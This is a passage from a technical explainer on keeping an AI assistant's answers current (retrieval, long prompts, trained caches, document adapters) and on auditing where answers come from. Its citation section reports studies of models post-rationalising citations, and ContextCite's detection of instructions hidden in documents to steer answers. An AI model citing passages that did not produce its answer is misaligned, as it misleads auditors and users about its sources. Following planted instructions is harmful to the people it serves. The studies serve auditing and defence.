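Accuracy was 26 to 34 points lower with ten retrieved passages than with the articles supplied. That gap includes any accuracy lost in finding the right articles among 609, so it doesn't show how retrieval compares with long-context prompting on the same documents. Retrieving 200 passages instead of ten recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the models were then reading about 51,000 tokens, almost as many as when the articles were supplied. Banerjee and colleagues did not test keyword search, query rewriting or agentic search, all of which might have found more of the facts.

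The table also shows that GPT-5, given ten passages, answered 60% of the questions correctly, although the passages held all the evidence for only 28%. It must often have guessed or filled the gaps from its weights, so an auditor can't assume that a correct answer came entirely from the passages.

Splitting documents causes another kind of miss. In a second test, Banerjee and colleagues asked models about one of eleven research papers, identifying it only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. A passage from the middle of a paper usually contains neither. The models wrongly declined to answer 24 to 40% of the answerable questions when given retrieved passages, compared with 13 to 18% when given all eleven papers in full. Adding titles and abstracts to the passages improved the scores of four of the five models, though this test used only 38 questions. The chemical company could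 attach each document's title, author and date to every chunk from that document.

Some questions need more documents than a single search returns. If an engineer asks how many of the company's adhesives cure below 65 °C and there are 300 data sheets, a search that returns 20 chunks can't provide the answer. The model would have to search many times or query a database of curing temperatures.

### The limits of one list per passage

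Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a store of n passages in which any set of k passages might be the right result for some question. For each set, there must be a possible question vector that scores all its members above everything else, by a margin of at least 2γ. They proved that the number of dimensions d, meaning the length of each list, must then satisfy

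d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets. The proof relies on the fact that question vectors for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many vectors at that distance.

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, sets of 20 from the company's 70,000 chunks require at least 76 dimensions. OpenAI's 256 dimensions are well above this minimum, but the number needed can be much higher. For pairs from 100 documents, the formula gives a minimum of 4, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test.

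They also built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Each question asks who likes a certain thing, and two descriptions are right. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right descriptions into their top 100 results. The models also failed on a version with only 46 descriptions, which can be solved with 12-dimensional vectors if the vectors are adjusted directly. Since the models had up to 4,096 dimensions, the theorem can't explain that failure. Something about how embedding models learn to summarise text must also be at fault. Training them on similar examples barely helped.

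BM25 was almost perfect on LIMIT because the questions and descriptions used the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the small version's descriptions with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while one leading embedding model's score fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 descriptions and 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. This suggests that a reranker could correct many of the mistakes, but only if the first search puts the right passage on the shortlist.

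Retrieving more passages makes that more likely, but the extra passages can also distract the model. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, found that Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o could fail even when given the right passage, because of the other passages retrieved with it. Sometimes passages that each led to the right answer alone led to a wrong one when combined. Newer models may cope better. In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, all three models were more accurate with 200 passages than with ten.

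### When the passage and the weights disagree

Suppose the search does find the corrected data sheet. Whether the answer changes then depends partly on what the model already knows.

If the model has never seen anything about K-20, its weights contain no figure that could conflict with the one in the document. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with news from after the models' training. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model answered 15.8% of the questions correctly without the news text and 69.8% with the right passages. Its remaining mistakes did not come from remembering an older version of the story.

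Retrieved text conflicts with what a model learned in training only when the model learned a different version of the same fact. In the experiment on world leaders by Lewis and colleagues, swapping the index changed most of the answers, so the model usually relied on the retrieved passages. But they had trained that model specifically to use retrieved text.

Banerjee and colleagues tested general-purpose models on text that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. They hid two sentences in long stretches of book text, one describing a character as vegan and the other giving the ingredients of a dish. The ingredients were true in the control version, such as salted cod in brandade, and false in the conflict version, such as minced lamb in falafel. A model has to rely on the false sentence to conclude that the vegan can't eat the falafel.

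GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept high accuracy despite the conflict. GLM-5.2 fell from 79% to 72%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 28% to 8%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Claude Sonnet models also fell sharply. GPT-OSS-120B did badly even without a conflict, so it may often have failed to find the sentences. A short list of retrieved passages should be easier to follow than two sentences hidden in a book, but this test doesn't measure that.

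Retrieved passages sometimes make a model's answers less accurate. On one set of 300 questions, Tang, Ni and colleagues found that the same Qwen model answered 33.7% correctly from its weights alone, but only 26% after a keyword search added three passages, apparently because the added text displaced correct answers.

Fine-tuning can make a model more or less likely to follow a retrieved passage over what it learned earlier. Tang, Ni and colleagues report that a model follows a passage that conflicts with its older knowledge more faithfully if an adapter trained on the same passage is attached. But Bhushan and colleagues' models, trained on lopsided questions about AI risks, gave the answer they had been trained to give even with the right passage in the context window. Similarly, if the chemical company's adapter was trained last spring on a hundred rewrites of the old data sheet, which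 gave 62 °C, the model may repeat that figure even with one retrieved passage that gives 65 °C in the window.

Documents in the store can also contradict each other. A maintenance log may repeat the old temperature, and the search may return both documents. Sayyad recommends recording which document is authoritative and when a newer one has replaced it. The model can use that information only if the software includes it with the passage.

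So editing the store should change the answer if the fact exists only in the archive, nobody has fine-tuned the model on it, and no old copy remains in the store. These experiments are weaker evidence for facts the model learned in training, and the result varies a lot between models. The company can check any fact by temporarily changing the figure to 71 and asking again.

### What an update costs

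To replace the K-20 data sheet, the software deletes the old version's 14 chunks from the index, splits the new version and embeds the new chunks. The embedding model processes about 11,000 tokens, without any training. Making the same correction in the weights could take 612,000 tokens of new training text.

OpenAI's service automatically splits, embeds and indexes each file added to it. After a file is removed, search results may still include its text for a short time, according to the guide. The archive's chunks and embeddings come to roughly 270 megabytes, which is within the first gigabyte of free storage.

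Changing the embedding model is a bigger job, because lists of numbers from two different models are not comparable. The company would have to embed all 70,000 chunks again, about 56 million tokens, though it still wouldn't have to train the language model. An agent that searches the files with grep has no index to rebuild, so its next search reads the edited data sheet directly.

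## Reading everything in the context window, and trained substitutes for it

If the company puts the whole folder on one product line into the context window, the model doesn't depend on a search that might miss the K-20 data sheet. But the computer has to process all 150 documents, about 900,000 tokens, to answer a question about one number, and the model may still fail to use the number or use it incorrectly.

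### Why long prompts are expensive

For every token, the model computes a query as well as a key and a value. The query at position i determines how much the model takes from each token j up to that point:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_t exp(q_i · k_t / √d).

Here q_i · k_j is a dot product, as in cosine similarity, d is the number of entries in each list, and the sum runs over all tokens up to i. The shares α_ij add up to 1, so a longer prompt divides the same total among more tokens.

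Before answering, the model compares each token of the prompt with itself and all the earlier ones, a stage called prefill. A prompt of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. The model then goes through the stored keys once for each token of the answer, and the work for each token grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

The KV cache also takes up memory. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, and for each token every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, each a list of 128 numbers. At 16-bit precision a number takes two bytes, so one token needs

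2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

which is where the figure of 0.33 megabytes comes from. (The first 2 counts keys and values, the last one bytes.) A 128,000-token prompt needs 42 gigabytes. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, give 84 gigabytes for the same length and precision. The formula gives that result with four bytes per number, so their figure appears to be twice what it should be.

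Users with different documents need separate caches, so long prompts limit how many people one chip can serve. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the number of tokens per second from an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 chip fell 77-fold when the prompt grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured the speed of newer open models and converted it into the cost of rented chips. Generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16,000-token window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers often don't notice, because providers tend to quote one price per million tokens regardless of prompt length.

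Window sizes still vary widely. Belcak and colleagues list 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, 256,000 for Kimi K2.6, and a million or slightly more for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Sol. *War and Peace*, at about 753,000 tokens, would fit only in the last three.

In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one 100,000-token prompt with the open model Qwen3-235B at 2.8 cents. At the same price per token, the company's folder would cost about 25 cents per question, and the 16,000 tokens of passages that OpenAI's search tool supplies would cost less than half a cent.

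Prompt caching avoids repeating the prefill. If forty engineers ask about the same folder, the service can compute its keys and values once, store them, and load them for each question. This works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, not on the question that follows. For the same reason, a change early in the prompt invalidates the cache from that point on. Correcting the temperature in the K-20 data sheet means reprocessing nearly 900,000 tokens if the sheet is the first of the 150 documents, but only about 6,000 if it is the last. Putting stable documents first and the question at the end therefore reduces recomputation.

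Caching doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate the answer, since the model still attends to all the stored keys for every new token. A cache shared by several users can also leak information between them, which is an access control problem.

### What happens to accuracy as the prompt grows

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information near either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". In many tests at the time, a model had to find one sentence hidden in a long text, which is easy when the question and the sentence share words. In 2025, Modarressi and colleagues removed those shared words in a test called NoLiMa. The previous section's example of the vegan and the brandade comes from that test.

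That same year, the search-database company Chroma published *Context Rot*, a report on how longer inputs affect models. Yufeng Du and colleagues found that length alone lowered accuracy, even when the model had all the right evidence.

Current models find hidden facts much more reliably. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts among thousands of unrelated sentences and asked a question that needed both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length up to a million characters (200,000 tokens or slightly more). Models still had difficulty with the harder NoLiMa texts. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for the line numbers of the evidence along with the answer, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points at lengths between 300,000 and 900,000 characters, but GPT-OSS-120B did not improve.

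A long prompt can be used for more than finding a fact. Suppose an engineer asks how many drums of K-20 are in hall 3 after a year of deliveries, withdrawals and transfers. The total isn't recorded in the logs, and a model that misses one transfer will get it wrong. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on tasks of this kind, such as following balls under shuffled cups or counting coins as they move between piles. It also tested whether models could learn a pattern, such as a chess player's style, from many examples.

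At 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had near-perfect recall but often did no better than simple guessing rules on the cups, the coins and a simulated market. Some models' scores on the new tasks fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Accuracy on pattern learning also fell at long lengths, even though more examples should make a pattern easier to learn.

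These results probably understate what a working system could do. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code, and some models reached their reasoning limit before they had an answer. An agent that could write a short program to add up the drums would avoid much of the problem.

The difficulty of a task can matter more than the length of the text. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks described in long texts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant but could be real. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder. Several frontier models did well on the easy versions, but all of them did very badly as the difficulty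 rose.

Training can improve how a small model uses a long text. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, rewarded Qwen models for correct answers and also for quoting useful passages while they reasoned. To score a quotation s, a second, frozen model computes

r = 1 − L(s | question, document) / L(s),

where L is the average next-token loss on the quotation. The reward is high if the quotation is hard to predict alone and easy to predict from the question and the document. On texts longer than 128,000 tokens, the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 23% to 39%. Rewarding only the final answer brought it to 32%.

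### Full text against retrieval

Li and colleagues found in 2024 that giving a model the full text generally produced more accurate answers than retrieval, but cost much more. Other studies found retrieval more accurate. LaRA, a 2025 benchmark, traced much of the disagreement to differences between the models tested, since only the weak ones did poorly on long texts.

Shim and colleagues ran LaRA's questions on nine models. The documents are novels, company reports and academic papers, with names changed so that models can't answer from memory. In one condition a model read the whole text, and in the other it read five passages from the same text, chosen by embedding search and a reranker. These are the average scores, in per cent, at about 128,000 tokens:

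| Task | Small open models, full text | Small open models, retrieval | Commercial models, full text | Commercial models, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a stated fact | 56.2 | 71.6 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Reason or calculate | 45.1 | 49.8 | 76.9 | 65.8 |
| Compare distant parts | 23.8 | 26.4 | 56.6 | 42.6 |
| Decline when the answer is absent | 49.5 | 70.9 | 58.4 | 74.1 |

The commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better with the full text on every task except the last, where they more often mistook something in the text for an answer when there was none. Five is few passages to retrieve, though. With fifty, the commercial models' score on comparisons rose to 52.4%, but they became worse at declining to answer.

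Shim and colleagues also trained a small network to decide how much to retrieve. It takes only the list of similarity scores as input, picks a range of ranks, and passes everything in that range to the language model. With the commercial models it averaged 76.2% over the four tasks, compared with 70.0% for the full text and 64.4% for retrieval, and used about half as many tokens as the full text. But each language model needs its own trained network.

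Newer models also score higher with the full text. In Banerjee and colleagues' test with eleven research papers, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) with all the papers in the context window than with the best form of retrieval. The test had only 38 questions, so those gaps amount to two to five questions. But in a test with 200 questions, three open-weight models showed gaps of 0.07 to 0.24, so the advantage is no longer confined to commercial models.

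*MINTEval* (2026) includes revision histories of Wikipedia pages and computer code. Given the full history, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly answered over 80% of questions about a single fact. Retrieval and memory systems did far worse.

Most of these comparisons test a single round of retrieval, which is weaker than letting the model search repeatedly. *SagaScale* (2026) used whole novels and found that agentic search beat a single search for nearly every model. GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models did even better with the whole book in the context window. Later models may have closed that gap. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files, let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol open parts of them, and frequently condensed the working history to keep the context short. The models lost little or no accuracy across a broad range of tasks.

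A company could also choose between retrieval and the full text for each question. Self-Route, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries retrieval first and supplies the full text only if the model responds that the question is unanswerable. It fails when the model answers confidently from incomplete passages. In Shim and colleagues' test at 128,000 tokens, Self-Route averaged 62.4% with the commercial models, lower than either method alone.

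Chen and colleagues make the choice before any search. Their router, a language model, sees the question, the document's title, type and length, and its opening lines. It then works through a checklist, asking for instance whether the evidence is likely to be scattered. The expected cost of a question is

C = C_route + p · C_full + (1 − p) · C_retrieval,

where p is the share of questions for which the router chooses the full text. Routing itself is cheap, at about 0.016 cents per decision with a 1.7-billion-weight model trained for the job, so the total depends mainly on p.

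A large model made the better choice 70% of the time with the checklist and 53% without it. Retrieval counted as the better choice unless the full text gave a better answer, so the 70% is hard to judge without knowing how often retrieval was right. When a 1.7-billion-weight model wrote the answers, the full text was better for only 18% of questions, so always retrieving would have been right 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that their router nevertheless offered a better balance of accuracy and cost than always retrieving, always reading the full text, or Self-Route.

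Reading 150 documents is hardly justified for a question about K-20's curing temperature, but it might be for a comparison of every adhesive in the chemical company's product line, especially if a strong model is available and the folder is already cached.

### Cartridges: training a smaller cache

If engineers ask about the same folder every day, the company might prefer to make a compact version of it once. Context distillation does this by training a small set of numbers to have the same effect on the model's answers as the folder's contents. The model learns to imitate its own behaviour when it has those contents in the window, rather than to predict text, as it does when fine-tuned on synthetic text.

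Eyuboglu and colleagues store the result as a KV cache, which they call a Cartridge. Their training method, self-study, works as follows:

1. The software freezes the language model and creates a cache with room for a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. It fills this cache with the keys and values of the document's opening tokens.
2. It takes a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document and picks one of five general kinds of instruction, such as asking for a summary or a practical use.
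3. With the chunk in its window, the model writes a question or request about it and then answers it.
4. The model processes this conversation twice, once with the chunk in the window (as the teacher) and once with only the Cartridge (as the student). Training adjusts the Cartridge's keys and values to bring the student's predictions closer to the teacher's.

For a Cartridge Z, the loss is

L(Z) = Σ_x Σ_i D_KL( P(· | c, x_<i) ‖ P_Z(· | x_<i) ),

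where x is a conversation, c the chunk it came from, and x_<i the tokens before position i. The divergence D_KL adds up P(w) · log(P(w) / P_Z(w)) over every possible next token w, and it is zero when the two predictions agree. If only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives "62" a probability of 90% while the student gives it 10%, the divergence is 1.76. Once the student reaches 80%, it falls to 0.04.

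When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a Cartridge on the raw text instead of the conversations, it reproduced the document almost perfectly but handled other kinds of questions badly. With self-study, small Llama models matched the quality they had with the full document in the window. On average over the tests, they used 38.6 times less memory and produced 26.4 times as many tokens per second at peak load.

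Self-study also worked on a 484,000-token textbook for a model with a 128,000-token window, because training needs only one chunk at a time. Two Cartridges were trained separately on different companies' annual reports, and when the software simply joined them end to end, a model could use them to answer questions about both.

Training one Cartridge for an 8-billion-weight model takes about half an hour on eight H100 chips, which costs about $15 at the $3.85 per chip-hour that Belcak and colleagues use. Dividing the company's archive into 300 collections of 100,000 tokens and training a Cartridge on each would cost roughly $4,600, though nobody has shown that an engineer could search across 300 Cartridges as easily as across 70,000 chunks.

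### What Cartridges did to other questions

In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) asked models questions unrelated to the loaded document. With a Cartridge, the models answered fewer general-knowledge questions correctly, followed instructions less well, and sometimes cited the document as the source of an unrelated answer. Putting the full document in the window caused some of the same problems, but the Cartridge caused more. Models with a Cartridge also tended to answer rather than decline when the document contained no evidence for an answer.

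This happens because the loss is computed only on conversations about the document, so nothing trains the Cartridge to leave answers to unrelated requests unchanged. Laguna and colleagues tried two repairs. One mixes general requests into the training and uses the model without any document as the teacher for them. Even 1% of such material helped substantially, and 5% removed much of the interference with little or no drop in performance on questions about the document.

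The other repair is a router that leaves the Cartridge unchanged. It compares the embedding of each new question with the embeddings of questions from self-study, and loads the Cartridge only if the ten nearest are similar enough on average. The router accepted over 90% of relevant questions and rejected over 90% of irrelevant ones. With the router, general abilities stayed close to those of the model without a Cartridge, but when the router wrongly rejects a question, the model answers without access to the document.

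### Adapters made from documents

Half an hour of training is too long for a document that arrives in the middle of a conversation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trained a second network, with 309 million weights, to produce a LoRA adapter directly from a document. The frozen language model first processes the text, and the second network turns the model's internal numbers into the two thin matrices B and A for each layer. For a long document, it makes one adapter per chunk and joins them. Training the second network requires a very large collection of documents and questions, but afterwards a new document needs only one pass and no further training.

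On SQuAD, a test with short Wikipedia passages, a 2-billion-weight Gemma model with such an adapter reached 82.5% of its score with the passage in its window. Making the adapter took less than a second. Ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results, though it would probably do better than Doc-to-LoRA if given hundreds or thousands of practice questions per document. On one test with longer texts and questions that combine several facts, the adapter gave 86% of the score reached with the text in the window.

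An adapter adds little when the document is already in the context window. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for each of 40 stories and medical records, then removed more and more of each document's KV cache. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap in wording with a reference answer. With most of the cache in place, the adapter made little difference to scores on the story questions and sometimes lowered them. With the entire cache gone, it added 13 to 21 points. With 1% of the cache left, it added about half as much.

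The adapter usually worked best when the unmodified model processed the document and the software switched the adapter on only for the answer. Training on questions and answers also mattered, since adapters trained on the raw text did barely better than no adapter. Even the good adapters scored only about 19 to 26 without the cache, so they recovered at most part of the document.

With many documents, the software also has to find the right adapter. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a single adapter, updated with one document after another, with a separate adapter for each document. The single adapter forgot so much that its scores on SQuAD were close to zero. With separate adapters and a search step to choose among them, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 46.6 out of 100, compared with 72.2 for ordinary retrieval of the text.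 Choosing the wrong adapter explains only part of the difference, because the score rose only to 57.0 when Zheng and colleagues supplied the right one.

### Deleting the file and editing the fact

Cartridges and document adapters leave the language model's own weights unchanged. If the company makes a separate file for each client, it can delete one client's file without affecting the others, which it can't do with last spring's adapter for the whole archive.

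Nobody can read such a file, just as nobody can read a model's weights. An auditor can load it and ask questions but can't list everything it contains. If the temperature changes, or a client's record has to be removed from a shared Cartridge made from 150 documents, the company can't edit that one item in the file. It has to correct the source text and make the file again. Remaking it takes half an hour of training for a Cartridge or about a second with Doc-to-LoRA.

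The company therefore has to keep the original documents. It will need them again when it changes language models, because each Cartridge works only with the model it was made for. Self-study also leaves behind conversations that repeat parts of the document, and the router in *Cartridges++* keeps a bank of questions drawn from them. If one of those questions names the client, the name stays in the bank after the company deletes the Cartridge.

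## Tracing an answer to its source

Suppose the assistant tells an engineer that K-20 cures at 62 °C and links to the data sheet. An auditor who asks where the number came from may want any of three records: the text available to the model, the text it cited, or the text that caused the answer. These can all differ, because the software may have put 20 chunks in the context window and the model may have cited one, while the figure came from another chunk or from the weights.

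With retrieval and long-context prompting, the company's own software assembles the prompt, so the company can keep an exact record of what was available to the model. The record should include the passages themselves, or at least their version numbers, because a log of file names alone becomes misleading as soon as somebody corrects the data sheet. With agentic search, the software can save every query and result. With a Cartridge or a document adapter, it can record which file it loaded, but not which part of the file affected the answer.

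When a model answers from its weights, no log shows which training documents the answer came from, because nothing in the computation points back to them. A complete list of training documents shows only what could have influenced the answer, and for a pretrained model that list can run to billions. Limited memory language models are an exception, since they look facts up in a database that can store a source with each one. A model also keeps using its weights when the software supplies passages, so even a perfect log of the context window doesn't show whether the model used what was in it.

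### Correct citations and faithful ones

A model generates its citations as text, like the rest of its answer, so a citation does not prove where a claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim. A correct citation is also faithful if the passage was among those given to the model and had a causal effect on the claim.

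Testers usually measure whether a citation is correct, using a second model to judge whether the cited passage implies the claim. Suppose last spring's adapter encodes a curing temperature of 62 °C for K-20. The model could answer from its weights, then find a passage in the data sheet that mentions 62 and cite it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The citation would be correct and would reassure anyone who opened the data sheet, even though the sheet had no effect on the answer.

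Some systems write the answer first and then search for passages that support it, so their citations can't reflect how the answer was produced. Others have the model write citations as it answers, which makes it possible, but not certain, that the citations reflect how it produced the answer. Citations can also support a part of the answer that the user didn't ask about. In one example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character was in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the title of the novel but none for "three months".

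### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalisation:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The tester copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for them.
3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

The copied words are often just a name, so they don't justify preferring the altered passage. Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model that Cohere trained for retrieval. It cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant but uncited in the first answer, 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document.

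In September, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) published a more controlled version, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case it answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still in the context window.

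Their measure subtracts what would have happened anyway:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted).

In the main version of the test, the words go into a retrieved passage that the first answer did not cite. Taking them out again restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always picks the likeliest next token, so it repeats its original answer. The second term is therefore zero. These are the results, as percentages of the claims tested:

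| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The last three columns show search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded an agent when its final answer matched a reference answer. None of them cited measurably more faithfully than the original. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points but could have missed one of two or three. R-Search did slightly worse than the original on all four sets of questions, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth.

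This is to be expected, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the citation is right. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the probe to the training and penalizing the agent whenever its citation follows the planted words. They gave the agents five fixed passages and did not let them search, so the agents may cite differently in normal use.

All these rates are far below 57%, but they don't show that the problem has shrunk. Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63 to 70% of second answers in which the original statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, and on that basis 57% would become about 36 to 40%. The studies also used different models and planted different words. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep its first citation, whereas the Qwen model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its first citation.

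The lack of a control matters most when the first answer had already cited the passage for another sentence. In that version, Khan and Bhuyan found that the new answer cited the altered passage somewhere 79 to 90% of the time. With nothing planted, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the answer already cited, so the raw rate only reflected that choice.

A citation that moves to the altered passage does not prove post-rationalisation. That passage now contains words from the claim, and Khan and Bhuyan had told the model to answer only from the passages, so it may have been following that instruction clumsily. They did not check by hand how often this happened. They also always added the words at the end of the passage, and models may give more weight to text there.

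A citation that stays the same under the test also doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could answer from its weights, cite the passage whose meaning fits best, and pass every time. The company would also have to run the test on its own documents, since the rates were much lower on web text than on Wikipedia and nobody knows why.

### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what prompts a citation. Van Dort and Heuss asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They asked each question twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form, and told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

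They then used activation patching, which copies one intermediate result from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant).

A score of 0 means the copied result made no difference, and a score of 1 means it was enough by itself to make the irrelevant run behave like the relevant one.

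Many components contributed to the decision to cite. In its first layer, the model processed the name "Uganda" in the document in a way that affected how it later processed the same name in the question. Replacing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Disrupting a single component in the middle layers removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could produce it alone.

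The internal values at "Kampala" were not among the most important, as they should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. In another test, strengthening the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Citing a document therefore seems to be partly separate from producing the answer, and it depends heavily on matching names.

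This evidence comes from one small model answering one-fact questions. Matching names is often a sensible way to find the right document, but it would be less useful in the company's archive, where the data sheet, the maintenance logs and the minutes all mention K-20.

### Removing text to see what changes

Without relying on citations, an auditor can test which passages caused an answer by removing text from the context window. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) calls this context attribution. It can identify a passage that the model misread, which a citation checker would reject because the passage doesn't support the answer.

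The simplest method is leave-one-out scoring. For a question Q, an answer R and a context C, the score of passage s_i is

score_i = log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without s_i).

The software computes how likely the original answer would have been without the passage, without having the model write a new answer. If removing the data sheet lowers the probability of "62 °C" from 95% to 5%, the sheet's score is log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94.

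Suppose the window contains the K-20 line twice, in passages A and B. The probability of "62 °C" is 95% if at least one of them is present and 5% if neither is. Removing A leaves the probability at 95%, because B is still in the window, so A scores log(0.95) − log(0.95) = 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Leave-one-out scoring therefore rates both passages as irrelevant, although together they account for the answer. This could happen often, because most sentences appear in two of OpenAI's overlapping chunks, and a search may well return both.

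ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, removes many passages at once:

1. The software divides the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. It makes a shortened context by keeping or dropping each part at random, with equal chances.
3. It computes the probability p of the original answer given this shortened context, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
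4. After a number of such runs, it fits the linear model b + Σ w_i · v_i to the results, where v_i is 1 if part i was present and 0 if it was not. The fitted weight w_i is the part's score. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most of the scores to zero.

With the two copies of the K-20 line, there are four possible cases:

| Left in the window | Probability of "62 °C" | log(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
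| A and B | 95% | 2.94 |
| Only A | 95% | 2.94 |
| Only B | 95% | 2.94 |
| Neither | 5% | −2.94 |

If all four occur equally often, A's score is the average with A minus the average without it, which is 2.94 − 0 = 2.94. B gets the same score. LASSO would lower both slightly. ContextCite finds the two passages that leave-one-out scoring missed.

But a linear model can't express "either one is enough". If the language model needed both passages, and the probability were 5% whenever either was missing, the scores would again be 2.94 each. To tell the two situations apart, the auditor has to remove A and B separately and then together. Extra copies also lower the scores. With five copies of the line, all five are missing in only one random run out of 32, so each copy's score falls to 0.37.

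In practice, ContextCite needs few runs because a typical statement depends on only a handful of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with two small open models on questions and summaries. With 32 random removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out scoring, embedding similarity, and a method based on the model's attention to each sentence. The attention method came close with one model and did badly with the other. ContextCite also helps detect tampering. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a document to control the answer, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential text over 95% of the time.

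### Making removal cheaper

Leave-one-out scoring takes one computation for each passage, plus one for the full context. Scoring 20 retrieved chunks therefore takes 21 computations, which is manageable. The 150-document folder on one product line contains tens of thousands of sentences, and each sentence scored would require another pass through almost the whole folder.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts. The KV cache for the text before the removed passage stays valid, so reusing it saves about half the work without changing the scores. The software can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. A smaller model from the same family can do the scoring, since it only has to compute how likely the large model's answer is.

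Together these shortcuts could make scoring 300 or more times faster for models with around 70 billion weights, and the results stayed closer to exact leave-one-out scores than those of other methods. Scoring could take one-thirtieth as long as writing the answer. But the smaller model is a risky substitute if the auditor wants to know whether the answer came from the larger model's weights, because the smaller model may need a passage that the larger one could answer without.

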